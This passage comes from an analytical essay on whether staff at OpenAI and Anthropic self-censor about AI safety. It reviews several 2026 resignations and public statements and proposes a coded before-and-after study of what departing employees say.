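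Meyer also recalled that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner over a safety paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner was a board member at the time, not an employee, but staff who heard about the rebuke had an example of a paper angering the chief executive.

Cunningham, an economist, made his criticism in a farewell message to colleagues. Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*, citing WIRED, says he felt his team was moving away from genuine research and becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it was putting the technology into the world.

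Because Cunningham was writing to colleagues, he had less to gain from a dramatic accusation than someone addressing the public. But he wrote as he was leaving, so his message does not show that staff who stayed felt able to say the same. In the memo, Kwon disputed the criticism without punishing anyone, but also told the remaining economists what their leaders wanted, which could have changed what they chose to study.

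The three men worked on different subjects and left over about 18 months, so their agreement is good evidence that OpenAI restricted what its researchers published, but much weaker evidence that the researchers were afraid.

#### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Coxon's complaint was about the whole industry, and he did not say that anyone had silenced him. He had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote on 8 September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was far more responsible than OpenAI.

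He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had little time to object internally, and he gave up money that most people would have waited for, so his choice is weak evidence of what his colleagues would do.

His posts also show why a researcher must record what a person fears. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) relays his claim that executives tone down what they tell the press to seem reasonable, and admit to being afraid only in private. In The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he described colleagues who were thinking of buying rural property in case of unrest. These people feared AI, and nothing he said suggests they feared Anthropic. The executives may have been censoring themselves, but their aim was to seem reasonable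 to the public.

Coxon's contrast between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests selection on beliefs. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt they had to win the race. If he was right, some OpenAI staff stayed silent because they weren't worried. But this was one man's impression of two large workforces, and hundreds of OpenAI staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer.

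Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo.

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that its reliance on trial and error guaranteed periodic failures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch had reported no link between his resignation and the dismissal of the three safety researchers, which had become public shortly before.

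His account of working at OpenAI fits futility better than fear as an explanation for why staff don't act on safety concerns. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of his essay, reports that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, and that he concluded pressure for safety had to come from outside. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

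Altman attributed the loss of safety researchers to his "vibes" being a poor match for much of traditional AI safety work, in remarks to the New Yorker reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If that is right, the researchers left because they disagreed with him. They may also have thought that speaking up was futile, since staff who disagree with the chief executive may reasonably doubt that he will listen.

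None of the five said that fear had kept him quiet. This does not show that fear was rare, because some people are embarrassed to admit fear, and those who are still afraid are unlikely to publish an essay about it. But anyone who cites these resignations as proof of a chilling effect is inferring something the men did not say.

### Critics who kept their jobs

Several Anthropic employees backed Coxon within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, posted a similar warning in a personal capacity, and the researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, two safety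 staff at OpenAI wrote, also in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down.

These statements are evidence that Anthropic has no general ban on alarming speech. Nolan reported that the company was preparing to list on the stock market as early as October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Many employers would have punished a team leader for saying publicly at such a time that the company's product might kill everyone.

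But the speakers also had reasons to expect tolerance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about the dangers for years, and told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Gold and colleagues reported that Hubinger, in a follow-up post, pointed to the company's own risk report, in which Anthropic acknowledged the concern but judged that present models had little chance of gaining such power. Saying that AI may be catastrophic was therefore close to company policy. Criticising a particular launch, or supporting the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested, would have been a harder test of the company's tolerance.

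Seniority may have helped Hubinger and Marks speak publicly, since both lead teams and Anthropic would struggle to replace them. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That may be true, or junior staff may only seem less concerned because they feel less free to voice concerns, especially to someone who leads a team. A protected survey that recorded seniority in broad bands could test this.

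Joshua Achiam's case looks more like courage, because he criticised a specific decision by his employer and evidently thought he might be penalised for it. In October 2025, when he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, he responded to reports that the company had subpoenaed non-profits that criticised it. He wrote that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and that OpenAI should not become a frightening power. Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas as part of the company's response to Elon Musk's lawsuit.

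He kept his job, and had the title of chief futurist when he left in July 2026. That outcome is weak evidence about whether his worry was reasonable, because even with a 20% chance of dismissal he would have kept his job four times out of five. A junior engineer who made the same criticism might have faced a higher risk.

Three possible explanations for why some staff speak publicly predict different patterns. If speaking is safe, junior staff should also criticise specific decisions and report little fear of doing so. If seniority protects people, criticism should become more common with rank, even among people who are equally worried. If the speakers are unusually brave, they should expect much the same penalties as colleagues who share their views but stay silent. A researcher could test this by asking staff, before any controversy, what penalties they would expect for speaking, then recording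 who speaks when one arises.

Staff who can speak without being punished may still have no influence. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, described how the US government let officials who opposed the war voice their objections, while their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and gave it little weight. An AI company could treat the staff best known for raising safety concerns the same way. A study should therefore record whether anything changed after staff spoke, as well as whether anyone suffered for it.

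### Comparing the same people before and after they leave

Comparing staff who leave with staff who stay does not separate the effect of fear from differences in personality and belief. A within-person study avoids part of this problem by comparing what each person said in public before and after leaving. It could cover posts, papers, talks and interviews from the 12 months before and the 12 months after departure. It should exclude the month on either side of departure, so that the resignation statement does not account for any change it finds.

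Two people would code each item without seeing its date, after software had replaced phrases such as "my former employer" with neutral wording.

| What to code | Categories |
|---|---|
| Target | AI in general; the industry; the old employer; another company |
| Content | A general risk; a specific decision; a fact that only insiders knew |
| Fear expressed | Of AI; of a penalty from an employer; none |
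| Earlier objection | None mentioned; to colleagues; to managers; to the board; in public |
| What followed | Nothing; a reply; a change; a penalty |
| Reason for earlier silence | Fear; futility; loyalty; confidentiality; no worry at the time; none given |

The coders should work from the original words wherever possible. Gold and colleagues reported that Hubinger put the risk *under* 10%, but in the post that Nolan quotes, the figure is *greater than* 10%.

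The researcher should also check that the coders agree more often than they would by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 10% of items as critical of the old employer, and they agree on 90% of items. They would agree on 82% by chance, because they both mark most items as not critical. Kappa is therefore only 0.44, and the coders would need clearer rules.

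#### The comparison group

People often write more, or about different subjects, when they change jobs. A study of staff who resign over safety should therefore compare them with people in similar roles who changed employer at about the same time and gave no safety reason for leaving. If the comparison group also begins to criticise their old company, moving jobs probably explains some of the change among those who resigned over safety.

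In an illustrative study, 24 of 40 people who left in protest (60%) later criticise a specific decision by their old employer for the first time, as do 8 of 40 (20%) in the comparison group. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 60.

That would still not prove self-censorship, since people who leave in protest have something to criticise. The researcher needs to know whether they held the same view while employed. Private messages, drafts and diaries from that time could help. Suppose these show that 9 of the 24 already held the view and 5 did not, while the other 10 have no usable records. Then between 9 and 19 of them had kept an existing criticism out of public view, and the researcher could ask each of them why.

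Memories change after a resignation, so dated records are more reliable than recollections. Staff could create such records now without trusting anyone. An engineer could write down her opinions every few months, leaving out confidential facts, and keep the text private while publishing a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it would change if she altered a single word. If she later shared the text, anyone could confirm that she wrote it by the date she published the hash. She would need to add a random string to the text before hashing it, so that nobody could identify the text by testing guesses against the hash.

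#### What would point to self-censorship

Several other processes can also make someone more critical after leaving, and they should differ in timing and subject.

| Explanation | What the person's writing should show |
|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Criticism of the old employer rises soon after departure, on views that she had already recorded in private |
| New job | The change comes when the new job starts, and follows the new employer's subjects or interests |
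| Changed beliefs | Earlier private records show no such worry, and she becomes more critical of other companies too |
| Continuing NDA | She offers more opinions but reveals few facts from inside |

People who take six months off between jobs are especially informative, because if they start criticising their old company during the break, the change can't be due to a new employer. NDAs hide some of the change, so a small rise in criticism does not show that people were free to speak before they left.

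Researchers can also compare what former employees say before and after they sell their shares. Those who still hold shares have a financial reason to be careful, and if fear of losing money had held them back, they should become more outspoken after selling. But selling also removes their interest in the company's share price, so researchers should ask whether they had feared a penalty or had simply wanted the price to rise.

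The most convincing evidence of a chilling effect would be people who recorded specific criticisms in private, kept them out of their public writing while employed, published them soon after leaving, and said they had feared a penalty. Their public writing would change most in its criticism of their own employer and little on subjects that carried no risk. If they had instead recorded that managers never listened, a belief that speaking up was futile would better explain their silence.

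The known cases show how easily such a study could mislead. On 10 September 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, Robinson was using X to advertise a job editing OpenAI's safety reports. Less than a month later he called the company's culture broken. His public writing alone cannot show whether he had hidden a view he already held, changed his mind within weeks, or thought the company's carelessness made a careful editor more necessary.

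Achiam changed much less. According to 凤凰网, he wrote three months after leaving OpenAI that the company had not revealed enough about why it dismissed the three safety researchers, though he accepted that such staff should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like. He had also criticised a specific company decision while he worked there. A study that sampled only dramatic resignations would miss people like him and overestimate how much leaving changes what people say.
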